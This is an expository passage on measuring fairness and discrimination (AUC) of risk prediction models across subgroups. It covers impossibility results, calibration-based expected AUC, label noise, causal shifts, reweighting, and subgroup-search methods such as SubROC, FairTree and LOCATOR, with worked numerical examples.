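Cross-group AUCs can miss a smaller shift in scores. In one simulated example from Borkan and colleagues, the classes are so far apart that the subgroup's higher scores barely affect the ranking, and all three AUCs are at least 0.99. A badly placed threshold could still produce many more false positives in the subgroup. To detect such shifts, the researchers calculate an average equality gap for cases, which is the chance that a random case from the subgroup outscores a random case from the background, minus ½. They calculate a second gap for controls in the same way. In the age example, with the old as the subgroup, both gaps are 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5.

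### Criteria that cannot all hold

No choice of thresholds can satisfy every criterion when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an identity that holds in any group:

FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

Here FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, PPV is the positive predictive value and π is the base rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier produces no false positives.

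This was central to a dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica called the tool biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk label. The tool's developer replied that the predictive values were similar for both races. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if the predictive values and true positive rates were equal for both races, the false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones.

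Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores without a threshold. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores for cases across groups, and equal average scores for controls across groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the data allow perfect prediction. For all three to hold even approximately, the data must come close to one of those two situations.

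Some fairness criteria can still be satisfied together. In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined six common criteria based on yes-or-no decisions and found 12 possible combinations to which no other criterion could be added. None contained more than three criteria.

More fairness criteria can be met together if they only need to hold approximately. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, choose an achievable pair of true and false positive rates for each group using its ROC curve, then reach those rates by randomly mixing thresholds. On COMPAS and American income data, this approximately equalised the share of people flagged, both error rates and the predictive values, with little loss of accuracy beyond what the constraints required. Because the mixing is random, two people with the same score in the same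 group can receive different decisions. The method also needs enough data to estimate each group's curve, and Jiang and Dobriban warn that sampling noise in small groups can make the constraints impossible to satisfy.

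## Finding out why discrimination differs

Even the best possible model can have unequal AUCs across groups, because cases and controls may be harder to tell apart in some groups than in others. A lower AUC in one group therefore does not necessarily mean that the model is flawed.

### Unequal AUCs from a perfect model

A person's true risk is their chance of being a case, given every input available to the model. Suppose half of the people in group A have a true risk of 0.1 and half have 0.9, while in group B half have 0.4 and half have 0.6. If the model gives everyone their true risk, it is perfectly calibrated, and no other model with the same inputs could rank people better.

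Half of the people in each group are cases. In group A, 90% of cases have a score of 0.9 and 90% of controls have a score of 0.1. A random case therefore outscores a random control with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 0.18. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In group B, the case scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60.

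For any calibrated score, the AUC depends only on how spread out the risks are and on the base rate π:

AUC = ½ + D / (4π(1 − π))

D is the average absolute difference between the risks of two randomly chosen people. It is 0.4 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Retraining the model on the same inputs cannot raise group B's AUC. Only a new input, such as another blood test, could raise it, by separating people who now share a risk of 0.4 or 0.6 into those at higher and lower risk.

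### The AUC expected from predicted risks

Analysts rarely know the true risks, but they can calculate the AUC that a model would have if its predictions were calibrated. A person with a predicted risk of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a case and 0.7 of a control. Each pair of people then contributes in proportion to the chance that one is a case and the other a control:

expected AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) c(pᵢ, pⱼ) / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

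Here pᵢ is person i's predicted risk, and c(pᵢ, pⱼ) is 1 if pᵢ is larger than pⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The formula does not use observed outcomes. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, apply the same weights to the whole ROC curve.

An example of the method uses a model that has one normally distributed input and an AUC of 0.740 in the population where it was developed. The model is then applied, unchanged, to four new populations.

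| New population | Observed AUC | Expected AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Input half as spread out | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Input half as strongly related to the outcome | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The observed AUC is 0.641 in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In the second row, people are more alike and the predictions are still calibrated, so the drop is due to case mix. In the third, the predicted risks are as varied as before but too extreme for this population, so the model fits poorly. The expected AUC and a calibration plot together distinguish the two cases.

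A model can also have equal AUCs in two groups but fit one of them poorly. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a new population in which the input varied more but had a weaker effect. The AUC stayed at 0.92, although it would have been 0.96 if the predicted risks had been correct. A test for only a drop in AUC almost never detected the problem.

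They also developed a model of death after brain injury in one trial, where its AUC was 0.71, and checked it in 14 other studies. In one, the observed AUC was 0.68 and the expected AUC was 0.69, so the drop from 0.71 mostly reflected a narrower mix of patients. In another, the observed AUC was 0.69 but the expected AUC was 0.77. Refitting the model to that study's patients raised the AUC to 0.73, so some of the shortfall came from wrong coefficients. The rest seems to have arisen because the inputs predicted death less well in those patients.

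### When the expected AUC misleads

The expected AUC is unreliable if the predictions are miscalibrated. Suppose true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best possible AUC is 0.83. One model's predictions are the square roots of the true risks, which are too high, and another's are the squares, which are too low. Both models still rank people in order of true risk, so both have an observed AUC of 0.83. But the expected AUC is 0.80 for the model that overestimates risk and 0.875 for the one that underestimates it. An analyst who compared only the observed and expected AUCs would wrongly conclude that the second model separates people less well than it should.

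Agreement between the observed and expected curves does not prove calibration either. If a model's predicted odds are wrong by the same factor for everyone, the two curves can still be almost identical. Sadatsafavi and colleagues prove that the predictions are calibrated if the curves agree and the average predicted risk equals the share of people who are cases. Their test checks both conditions, simulating outcomes from the predicted risks to see how large the discrepancies get by chance. In one simulation with 1,000 people and an S-shaped calibration error, the test detected the error over 99% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard test of the calibration line's intercept and slope.

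Small groups make all of this harder. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that first recalibrates the predictions in each hospital, using information from the other hospitals, and then calculates the expected AUC. In simulations with 40 hospitals of 200 patients each, this reduced the typical error in a hospital's AUC from 0.047 to 0.028. However, the method pulls every hospital's estimate towards the average, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find groups for which a model works badly. The weakest hospital had a true AUC of 0.664, and the method overestimated it by 0.051 on average.

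These checks also cannot show whether a better model is possible. In group B, the people with a predicted risk of 0.4 might be a mixture of some with a true risk of 0.1 and others with a true risk of 0.9. The model would still be calibrated, and its observed AUC would match the expected one.

### Narrow ranges of risk and milder disease

The range of risk within a group is often narrow when the covariate that defines the groups is also an input to the score. In *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio*, Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify high blood pressure in a Chilean health survey. Its AUC was 0.890 overall but 0.760, 0.742 and 0.746 within age bands. Age was an input, as in the colorectal cancer models, so people in the same band differed less in predicted risk than people across the whole sample.

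Removing age from the inputs does not remove the effect. The overall AUC without age was still 0.864, probably because other inputs also carry information about age. One of them, an estimate of kidney function, includes age in its formula.

If a group's AUC is lower because its range of risk is narrow, its predicted risks also vary less, its expected AUC is also lower, and calibration remains good. Because it is wider, an age band from 20 to 49 usually contains more variation in age-related risk than one from 70 to 74, and its AUC may be higher for that reason alone.

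This explanation is less convincing when the score leaves age out. *Validation of a risk prediction tool for coronary heart disease* evaluated a score that sorts women into categories of relative risk. The AUC was 0.71 in women aged 55 or under and 0.59 in those over 70. Adding age to the score raised the overall AUC from 0.62 to 0.71, so the categories did not contain most of the information in age. The risk factors may be less informative in older women, or may vary less among them.

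Milder disease among cases can lower the AUC without any change in how the model scores a given patient. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in controls, 1 in mild cases and 2 in severe cases. The AUC is 0.76 for mild cases and 0.92 for severe ones. A group in which 80% of cases are severe has an AUC of 0.89, while a group in which 20% are severe has an AUC of 0.79. If severity explains the gap, it shrinks or disappears when the analyst compares cases of the same severity. Cases also score lower in the group with the lower AUC, while controls score about the same in both groups.

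### Wrong labels, missing labels and selection

Errors in the labels lower the measured AUC even if the model ranks people just as well. Let α be the share of labelled cases who are really controls, and β the share of labelled controls who are really cases. If the errors are unrelated to the score within each true class, then

measured AUC = ½ + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½)

Noisy test labels can make a good model appear to discriminate poorly. For example, with a true AUC of 0.85, α = 0.20 and β = 0.05, the measured AUC is 0.76. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites an earlier proof that this kind of noise does not change which ranking has the highest AUC.

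Label errors are often not random. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers errors that are more likely near the boundary between the classes, which is plausible when people assign the labels. Such errors usually lower the AUC less than random ones do, because the mislabeled cases tend to have middling scores. If doctors miss the cases that look healthiest, and the model also gives those patients low scores, the measured AUC can even rise. To check for label errors, experts can relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the scores. If the gap shrinks with the new labels, errors in the old labels were part of the cause.

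Wrong labels in the training data can make the model itself worse. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment with medical images in which researchers deliberately labelled some sick members of one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on clean labels, and tested them all on clean data. Performance did not drop significantly when the images gave little indication of group membership, but it dropped more for the mislabelled group when the groups were easier to tell apart, because the model could then learn a separate, wrong rule for that group instead of the correct one from everyone else.

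Biased labels can also shift a threshold. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) studied breast density on mammograms and mislabelled images from one subgroup, in a setting where the subgroups were hard to tell apart. When the threshold was set on clean validation data, error rates stayed close to those of a model trained on clean labels. When it was set on biased data, the true positive rate fell by almost 0.10 in every subgroup and the false positive rate by 0.05 to 0.07. When both rates fall together, the threshold may have moved while discrimination stayed about the same.

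Missing labels can bias the AUC in either direction. Suppose a model correctly predicts everyone's risk in a group where a third of people have a risk of 0.1, a third 0.5 and a third 0.9. Its AUC is 0.86. If doctors never test the people with a risk of 0.1, their outcomes are unknown. Leaving them out lowers the AUC to 0.74, because the remaining people are more alike in risk. Counting them as healthy raises it to 0.90, because the missed cases become low-scoring controls.

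An analyst can look for this problem by plotting, for each group, the share of people with a label against the score. If everyone had some chance of being tested, giving more weight to tested people who resemble the untested can correct the AUC. This weighting cannot help in this example because nobody with a score of 0.1 was tested.

Selection into the data has similar effects. If people enter a dataset because of their inputs, such as a referral for high blood pressure, the range of risk changes and the AUC may change too. If entry depends only on whether they are cases, the AUC stays the same but calibration changes. If it depends on both, the AUC can rise or fall. For example, a hospital that sees only the sickest patients from remote areas may overestimate how well a model works for people who live there. Comparing the sample's ages, severity and scores with those of the intended population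 can reveal such differences.

### Too little training data and relations the model missed

When a model is trained on too few people from a group, its AUC for that group is often much higher in the training data than in new data. Developers can check whether a shortage of data contributes to the group's lower AUC by retraining the model with more and more members of the group and testing each version on the same new people. If the AUC keeps rising, the shortage is part of the cause. If it levels off below the other groups' AUC, more data of the same kind will probably not help.

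A model can also miss a relation that holds only in one group. For instance, blood pressure might predict strokes strongly in younger people and weakly in older ones, while the model uses one effect for everyone. The direct check is to fit a separate model for the weaker group, or let the effects differ between groups, and see whether the AUC rises in people whose data weren't used for fitting. Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) recommend refitting when predicted risks vary widely in a weak group but the observed AUC is well below the expected one (*Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*).

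*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents tests for a related problem, a drop in performance after a model moves to a new time or place. The procedure first looks for a sizeable subgroup with a large drop. It then tests whether changes in the inputs, or in how they relate to the outcome, could have caused the drop, and which variables might be responsible.

### What causal graphs predict

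Some of these explanations can be worked out in advance from how the inputs and the outcome are related. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The inputs influence the outcome in some graphs, as when smoking leads to a later heart attack, and the outcome influences the inputs in others, as when pneumonia causes a fever. In these graphs, some unobserved factor that affects the inputs or the outcome varies between groups, but group membership is not itself a cause.

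| Type of difference | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The risk at given inputs | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally harmful in both |
| Outcome shift | The risk at given inputs | The inputs | An unmeasured exposure raises one group's risk |
| Label shift | The base rate | The inputs of cases, and those of controls | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
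| Presentation shift | The inputs of cases, of controls or of both | The base rate | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms |

Pfohl and colleagues show that optimal prediction does not guarantee equal performance on every measure in any of these settings. Groups A and B above are an example of covariate shift. Their result holds even with unlimited, representative data, so an unequal AUC is not by itself evidence that developers collected too little data or trained the model badly.

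Label shift is a partial exception for the AUC. If a model does not use group membership, its scores have the same distribution among cases in both groups, and likewise among controls, so its ROC curve is the same in each group. An optimal model that uses group membership multiplies the odds of everyone in a group by the same factor, which leaves the ranking within the group, and therefore its AUC, unchanged.

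van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, applies the same reasoning to models that move between hospitals. If inputs influence the outcome, as they often do in prognosis, a change in case mix alters discrimination but leaves a well-calibrated model calibrated. If the outcome influences the inputs, as in much of diagnosis, discrimination stays the same and calibration changes.

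The evidence for this is suggestive. In 1,170 validations of heart disease models, changes in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data on calibration were too limited for a similar comparison. Many diagnostic models also use inputs such as age, which are not effects of the disease. The sensitivity and specificity of real diagnostic tests often vary with how common the disease is, which would not happen under pure label shift.

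### Reweighting the evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether differences in the inputs account for a gap. For each group:

1. Estimate the probability that a person with given inputs belongs to the group.
2. Weight everyone in the whole dataset by this probability, so that the inputs have the same distribution as in the group.
3. Calculate the model's AUC, or another measure, in the weighted data.
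4. Subtract it from the group's own AUC. The result is called T.

If T is close to zero, the model performs about as well on people with similar inputs from the whole population as it does on the group, so the mix of inputs can account for the gap. The analyst can also weight on the outcome or the score. Weighting on the outcome removes the gap under label shift if the model does not use group membership. Weighting on the score tests whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in every group, and T should be zero for an optimal model that uses group membership. Under outcome shift and presentation shift, neither the inputs alone nor the outcome alone generally explains the gap.

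For example, take two groups of equal size in which the same inputs always mean the same risk:

| True risk | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Group D | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

A perfect model has an AUC of 0.89 in group C and 0.71 in group D. To match group D, the analyst gives a weight of 0.2 to everyone with a risk of 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.8 to everyone else. The weighted AUC is 0.71, so T is zero.

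### How reweighting can excuse a bad model

Pfohl and colleagues warn that reweighting can mislead if the model fits poorly. Suppose the training data contained few people with middling risks, so the model gives a score of 0.5 to everyone whose true risk is 0.4 or 0.6. The AUC stays at about 0.88 in group C but falls from 0.71 to 0.64 in group D, where most people have middling risks.

T is still zero for group D, because the model fails in the same way for people with the same inputs in group C. The scores are also calibrated in both groups, and the observed AUCs equal the expected ones. An analyst using only the checks so far would attribute the gap to case mix, even though a better model would raise group D's AUC by more than 0.06. The analyst can discover this only by training a better model or by finding that the inputs still predict the outcome among people with the same score.

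Reweighting on the inputs is also uninformative when the inputs reveal which group a person belongs to. In that case, nobody in group A has the same inputs as anybody in group B, so weighting the population to match group B reproduces group B, and T is zero whatever the cause of the gap. This matters for medical images, which can reveal characteristics such as race even when doctors cannot see those characteristics in the images. Before interpreting T, an analyst should check how much the groups' inputs overlap.

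### Income and public insurance in the census data

Pfohl and colleagues tried their method on American Community Survey data from California. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, and another was to predict whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. They trained gradient-boosted trees with and without race and ethnicity as an input, and compared six groups.

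For income, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly, and differences in the other inputs explained much of the variation in performance. For public insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other inputs generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same recorded age, education, disability status and other inputs apparently had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group. The survey data do not show why, and the researchers did not know the true causal graph for either task.

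The smallest group in the income data, labelled "Other", combined American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people, and included 8,910 of about 950,000 people. At the same score, this group's chance of a high income differed from that of other groups. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small. Poor fit may explain this case better than case mix does, even though inputs accounted for much of the variation in performance across groups.

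### A group served worse is served worse

A strong objection to explaining gaps away is that people in the group with worse discrimination bear the extra errors whether the cause is case mix, bad labels or careless training. If a clinic treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5, the perfect model misses 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B, and it flags the same percentages of controls.

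The case mix can also depend on which inputs the developers chose. Group B's true risks are 0.4 and 0.6 only given those inputs. The developers may have picked measurements that work well for the majority, and a different test might separate group B's cases from its controls as well as these do in the majority. Explaining a difference by the inputs can hide an injustice. If social discrimination keeps members of one group out of well-paid occupations, occupation may "explain" a difference in predicted income without making that difference fair. Pfohl and colleagues leave these questions open and assume that accurate prediction for every group serves fairness.

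Bissoto and colleagues found AUCs from 0.67 to 0.89 and sensitivities from 0.10 to 0.98 across groups of chest X-rays. They argue that differences in the prevalence of enlarged hearts, often used to excuse such gaps, cannot fully explain these results because neither measure depends directly on prevalence. This argument is fair, but it does not rule out differences in severity or in the range of risk, which can change both measures.

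Finding the cause matters because it determines the remedy. Refitting the model may help if it missed a relation, and relabelling may help if the labels are wrong, but neither would help group B, which needs a more informative test. Developers could equalise the AUCs by adding random noise to group A's scores, but this would harm group A without helping group B.

The group with the higher AUC is not always better served. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, examined APACHE IV, a score that predicts death in intensive care. It had a higher AUC for African American patients, whose predicted risks were more spread out, but those predictions were badly miscalibrated. A hospital that used the predicted risks directly could make worse decisions for these patients despite the better ranking, and recalibrating the score would help them more than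 trying to raise its AUC.

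## Searching for weak subgroups that were not named in advance

An audit that compares only groups named in advance can miss other weak groups, such as older women who take blood pressure medication. Several methods search for such groups automatically. Ten yes-or-no characteristics already define 4,520 candidate groups if each group combines up to four conditions.

### The worst of many groups

Suppose a score has a true AUC of 0.80 in each of 50 separate groups, each with 20 cases and 80 controls. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, one group's estimated AUC has a standard error of about 0.063. The lowest of the 50 estimates will typically be about 0.66. With 1,000 groups, it will typically be about 0.60, which would have a p-value of about 0.001 if that group alone were tested against 0.80. If the analyst collected new data from that group, the new estimate would probably be around 0.80.

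An analyst can correct for every group that the search could have returned, or search one part of the data and test the groups found there in another part. With 4,520 groups, a Bonferroni correction requires a gap of about 4.4 standard errors. If the analyst instead searches half of the data and tests the five worst groups in the other half, the required gap is only 2.6 standard errors. Halving the data makes each standard error 1.4 times as large, so this gap equals about 3.6 standard errors from the full data. Splitting can therefore detect a smaller gap in this example, provided that the weak group ranks among the five worst in the search half.

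A permutation test can also correct for the search if the analyst repeats the whole search on every shuffled dataset and compares the worst gap in the real data with the worst gaps in the shuffled data.

### SubROC

Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, search for groups that a short list of conditions defines, such as women in rural areas. They rank each group by

(number of people)^α × (class balance)^β × (overall AUC − group AUC)

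Class balance is the size of the rarer class divided by the size of the more common one. The user chooses α and β, and setting both to zero ranks groups by the AUC gap alone. To avoid listing many versions of the same group, the method subtracts from each group's value the highest value among the broader groups that contain it. It also calculates an upper limit on how bad any narrower group could be, which lets it skip many groups. In the largest dataset, this cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

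The researchers divided each dataset into four equal parts, for training the model, searching for weak subgroups, testing the subgroups found and evaluating the results. To test a subgroup, they drew 1,000 random sets of people with the same numbers of cases and controls and counted how many had an AUC gap at least as large as the subgroup's. They then applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which is stricter than Benjamini–Hochberg and remains valid when the subgroups overlap.

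The table compares a plain search for the largest AUC gap with the full method, using α = β = 1. Sizes and gaps are averages over the top five groups.

| Dataset (records) | Plain search: group size | Plain search: AUC gap | Plain search: significant | Full method: group size | Full method: AUC gap | Full method: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (199,523) | 25 | 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 0.05 | 99 of 100 |
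| Adult (48,842) | 27 | 0.92 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 0.06 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank (45,211) | 22 | 0.83 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 0.16 | 22 of 100 |
| Credit (30,000) | 24 | 0.75 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 0.12 | 38 of 100 |
| Approval (690) | 29 | 0.64 | 0 of 5 | none | none | 0 of 41 |

The plain search found very large gaps, but only 1 of its 25 groups was statistically significant. The published class ratios imply that these groups had, on average, about one member of the rarer class, so a single person largely determined each AUC. The full method found much larger groups with much smaller gaps. Many of its 99 significant groups overlap, so they represent fewer than 99 separate weaknesses.

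Siegl and colleagues also planted a weak group of 54 people in the Adult data by reversing their scores, which lowered the group's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full method ranked close matches to this group at the top, while the plain search did not find it. Few real failures are this extreme, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method finds moderate ones.

The test has two weaknesses. It can give a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any correction for multiple testing, although 1,000 draws only justify p < 0.001. The random sets also contain the full mix of people, so a group defined by age can have a significantly lower AUC than the random sets merely because its members are closer in age, as in the colorectal cancer models.

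### Trees

A decision tree splits people into two groups based on one characteristic, then splits each group again. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) adapts trees to find groups across which a model's performance differs.

Their simplest version, CART-TO, calculates a loss for each person, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, and grows an ordinary regression tree to predict it. This cannot work for the AUC, which compares pairs of people. Their other algorithm, PASD, chooses the split that maximises

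(performance on the left − performance on the right)² / variance of the difference

For the AUC, this statistic is the square of the z-statistic for comparing two separate groups. Because the algorithm tries many splits and keeps the best, the first tree is usually too large, so the researchers prune it. PASD-1 picks the final tree by how well it predicts individual losses in cross-validation, so it cannot use the AUC either. PASD-2 can use it, because it recalculates the split statistics in the held-out data and subtracts a penalty for each split (4 by default). A statistic of 4 corresponds to z = 2, or a p-value of about 0.05 for a single split chosen in advance.

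Zhang and colleagues recommend growing the tree on one part of the data and estimating performance in the final groups on another, so that the estimates are unbiased. They tested the three versions on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, each with 1,000 people and six characteristics.

| Setting and result | CART-TO | PASD-1 | PASD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true difference: tree splits anyway | 4.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
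| Two true groups: correct tree | 91.3% | 86.4% | 95.7% |
| Four true groups: correct tree | 4.3% | 7.4% | 3.2% |
| Four true groups: tree splits on an irrelevant characteristic | 30.8% | 47.9% | 5.5% |

PASD-2 rarely reported false groups, but it often missed real ones. In the four-group setting, the model's expected squared error was 4 in one group, 5 in two and 8 in the fourth, and PASD-2 made too few splits 91% of the time. All of these simulations measured squared error, so they do not show how often an AUC tree would report false groups.

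The researchers used the AUC to evaluate a model of six-year cancer risk on data from 48,909 people in a lung cancer screening trial. They repeated the cross-validation with 1,000 random seeds, and 70% of the runs found no subgroups. They conclude that the AUC does not vary substantially, but the evidence for this is weak because the method often misses real subgroups and the other 30% of runs did split the data.

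A search of the COMPAS data for differences in specificity found values below 0.3 for defendants with more than 14 prior offences and around 0.9 for those over 37 with three or fewer. A shared threshold can cause such a gap even if the AUC is the same in both groups.

### FairTree and losses for each person

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, also builds a tree from individual errors, but chooses splits with a method from psychometrics. The error for person i is the residual Rᵢ, the prediction minus the outcome. To test whether errors change with age, the algorithm sorts n people from youngest to oldest and adds up their residuals, after subtracting the overall mean R̄:

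W(t) = (1/(σ√n)) Σ (Rᵢ − R̄), summed over the youngest share t of people

Here σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. If the average error does not depend on age, W fluctuates around zero. If the model overestimates risk in the young and underestimates it in the old, W climbs and then falls. A maximum distance from zero above 1.358 is significant at the 5% level. The algorithm then splits the sample at that maximum and repeats the test in each part.

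This fluctuation test covers all possible age cut-offs at once, so it avoids the false alarms that come from testing each one separately. For an unordered variable such as occupation, the algorithm orders the categories by average error in half of the data and runs the test on the other half. A similar test on squared residuals checks for changes in how much the errors vary. FairTree also has a permutation version, which tests the possible cut-offs one by one. In Debelak's simulations, both versions had a satisfactory false-positive rate, and the fluctuation test had more power.

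Neither version measures discrimination. Consider three groups in which a model gives everyone their true risk:

| True risks in the group | Mean residual | Mean squared error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| All 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| All 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

FairTree's tests cannot distinguish the mixed group from the group in which everyone has a risk of 0.1, even though the AUC is 0.90 in the first and 0.50 in the second. With enough data, the tests would distinguish the group with a risk of 0.1 from the group with a risk of 0.5, although both have an AUC of 0.50. Debelak interprets more variable errors as a sign that a model is unreliable, but for yes-or-no outcomes they can simply mean that the risk is closer to 50%.

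### A localized AUC

In October 2026, Ren and colleagues proposed a way to search with the AUC itself without first dividing people into groups. Their localized AUC, or LAUC, estimates how well a model separates cases from controls among people who resemble a given person i:

LAUC(xᵢ) = Σₖ Σₗ wᵢₖ wᵢₗ c(pₖ, pₗ) / Σₖ Σₗ wᵢₖ wᵢₗ

The sums run over every case k and control l, and c compares their predicted risks as in the formula for the expected AUC. The weight wᵢₖ measures how similar person k is to person i. If all weights are equal, the LAUC is the ordinary AUC.

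The weights depend on the Gower distance d, which averages the differences between two people over all recorded characteristics. A yes-or-no characteristic contributes 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. A numerical one contributes the difference divided by the characteristic's range. The weight is then

w = (1 − d)¹⁵

so it is 1 for identical people, 0.21 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.005 at a distance of 0.3.

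Ren and colleagues say that this avoids the loss of power that comes from dividing the data. The formula includes everyone, but dissimilar people get almost no weight, so the estimate still depends on a limited number of similar cases. The exponent of 15 plays the same role as a bandwidth in kernel smoothing. Ren and colleagues took it from earlier work on clinical trials and acknowledge that it may not suit every dataset. Every characteristic also counts equally, whether or not it is relevant to the model. With 20 characteristics, two people who differ only in age, by half its range, have a distance of 0.025 and a weight of 0.68, so old and young people can count as close neighbours.

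The LAUC is the basis of a search algorithm called LOCATOR:

1. Split the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Calculate the LAUC for every person in the training set.
3. Train a machine-learning model, built from boosted decision trees, to predict the log odds of the LAUC from people's characteristics.
4. Apply this model to the test set and split people at the median prediction into a weak and a strong region.
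5. Calculate the ordinary AUC in each region.

The analyst can then use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to see which characteristics are associated with a low LAUC.

### Weak and strong regions of a heart-risk model

The researchers applied LOCATOR to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's model of cardiovascular risk, which guides treatment for high cholesterol and blood pressure. They used an American health survey of 17,748 adults, 756 of whom later died of cardiovascular disease. PREVENT also predicts non-fatal events, but the survey recorded only deaths.

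The boosted trees predicted the LAUC in the test set with an R² of 0.97. Similar people have similar weights and therefore similar LAUCs, even when the variation in LAUC is due to chance, so the high R² is not evidence that PREVENT works better for some people than for others.

In the test set, the ordinary AUC was 0.88 in the strong region, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 0.93. For the weak region, the paper gives 0.78 in some places and 0.73 in another. The printed interval, 0.69 to 0.77, excludes 0.78 and is centred on 0.73, so 0.73 is probably the correct figure. The strong region had only 37 deaths, compared with 190 in the weak one.

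The researchers chose the random seed with the largest difference, which probably exaggerated the gap as well. Over 100 seeds, the AUC averaged 0.822 in the strong region and 0.744 in the weak one, a difference of about 0.08. Choosing a seed by its test result makes the test set part of the search, and the published intervals do not account for this.

UK Biobank, a British health study, provides much better evidence. Ren and colleagues applied the rule learned in the American data to 355,122 of its participants. The AUC was 0.761 (0.742 to 0.781) in the region predicted to be strong and 0.708 (0.697 to 0.719) in the region predicted to be weak. The difference of 0.053 is much smaller than the gap from the selected seed, but it is more than four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation.

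### How a perfect ranking produces a weak region

A confirmed gap does not show that PREVENT is flawed. LOCATOR also found a gap in one of the researchers' simulations, where the score ranks people exactly by their true risk. Half of the simulated people are cases, and the score is a single input that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in controls and 1.19 in cases. The score's overall AUC is about 0.80, but LOCATOR found a strong group with an AUC of 0.88 and a weak one with an AUC of 0.69, and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

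This happened because LOCATOR formed the groups using the score's own input. The weak group contains people with scores near the middle, where cases and controls overlap heavily. The strong group combines people with very low scores, who are mostly controls, and people with very high scores, who are mostly cases. Splitting the population by distance from the midpoint between the two means would give AUCs of about 0.65 and 0.88 without any algorithm.

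The researchers also ran a negative control, in which LOCATOR's final model could use only random noise and not the score's input, and the groups' ROC curves overlapped as they should. In the analysis of PREVENT, however, LOCATOR used age, smoking and other PREVENT inputs. In one test sample, people in the weak region had a mean age of 57, compared with 46 in the strong region, and 39% of them took blood pressure drugs, compared with 9%. Some or all of the gap in UK Biobank could therefore come from how the regions divide PREVENT's inputs.

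Ren and colleagues note that a region can be weak for different reasons, and they propose a way to diagnose the cause from the spread of predicted risks and the observed and expected AUCs.

| Finding in the weak region | Proposed explanation | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Varied predicted risks, observed AUC well below expected | The model misses a relation that holds there | Refit the model |
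| Similar people with similar predicted risks, observed AUC close to expected | The sample lacks variety | Recruit more varied people or measure something new |
| Varied people with similar predicted risks | An important input is missing, or the sample happens to share one value of it | Add inputs or change the sample |
| Cases and controls overlap, with varied predicted risks and observed AUC well below expected | The available inputs cannot separate them | Measure something new |

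To check whether predicted risks are too similar, the researchers compare the variance of the risks' log odds inside and outside the weak region. They require new data for this test because reusing the search data would bias it.

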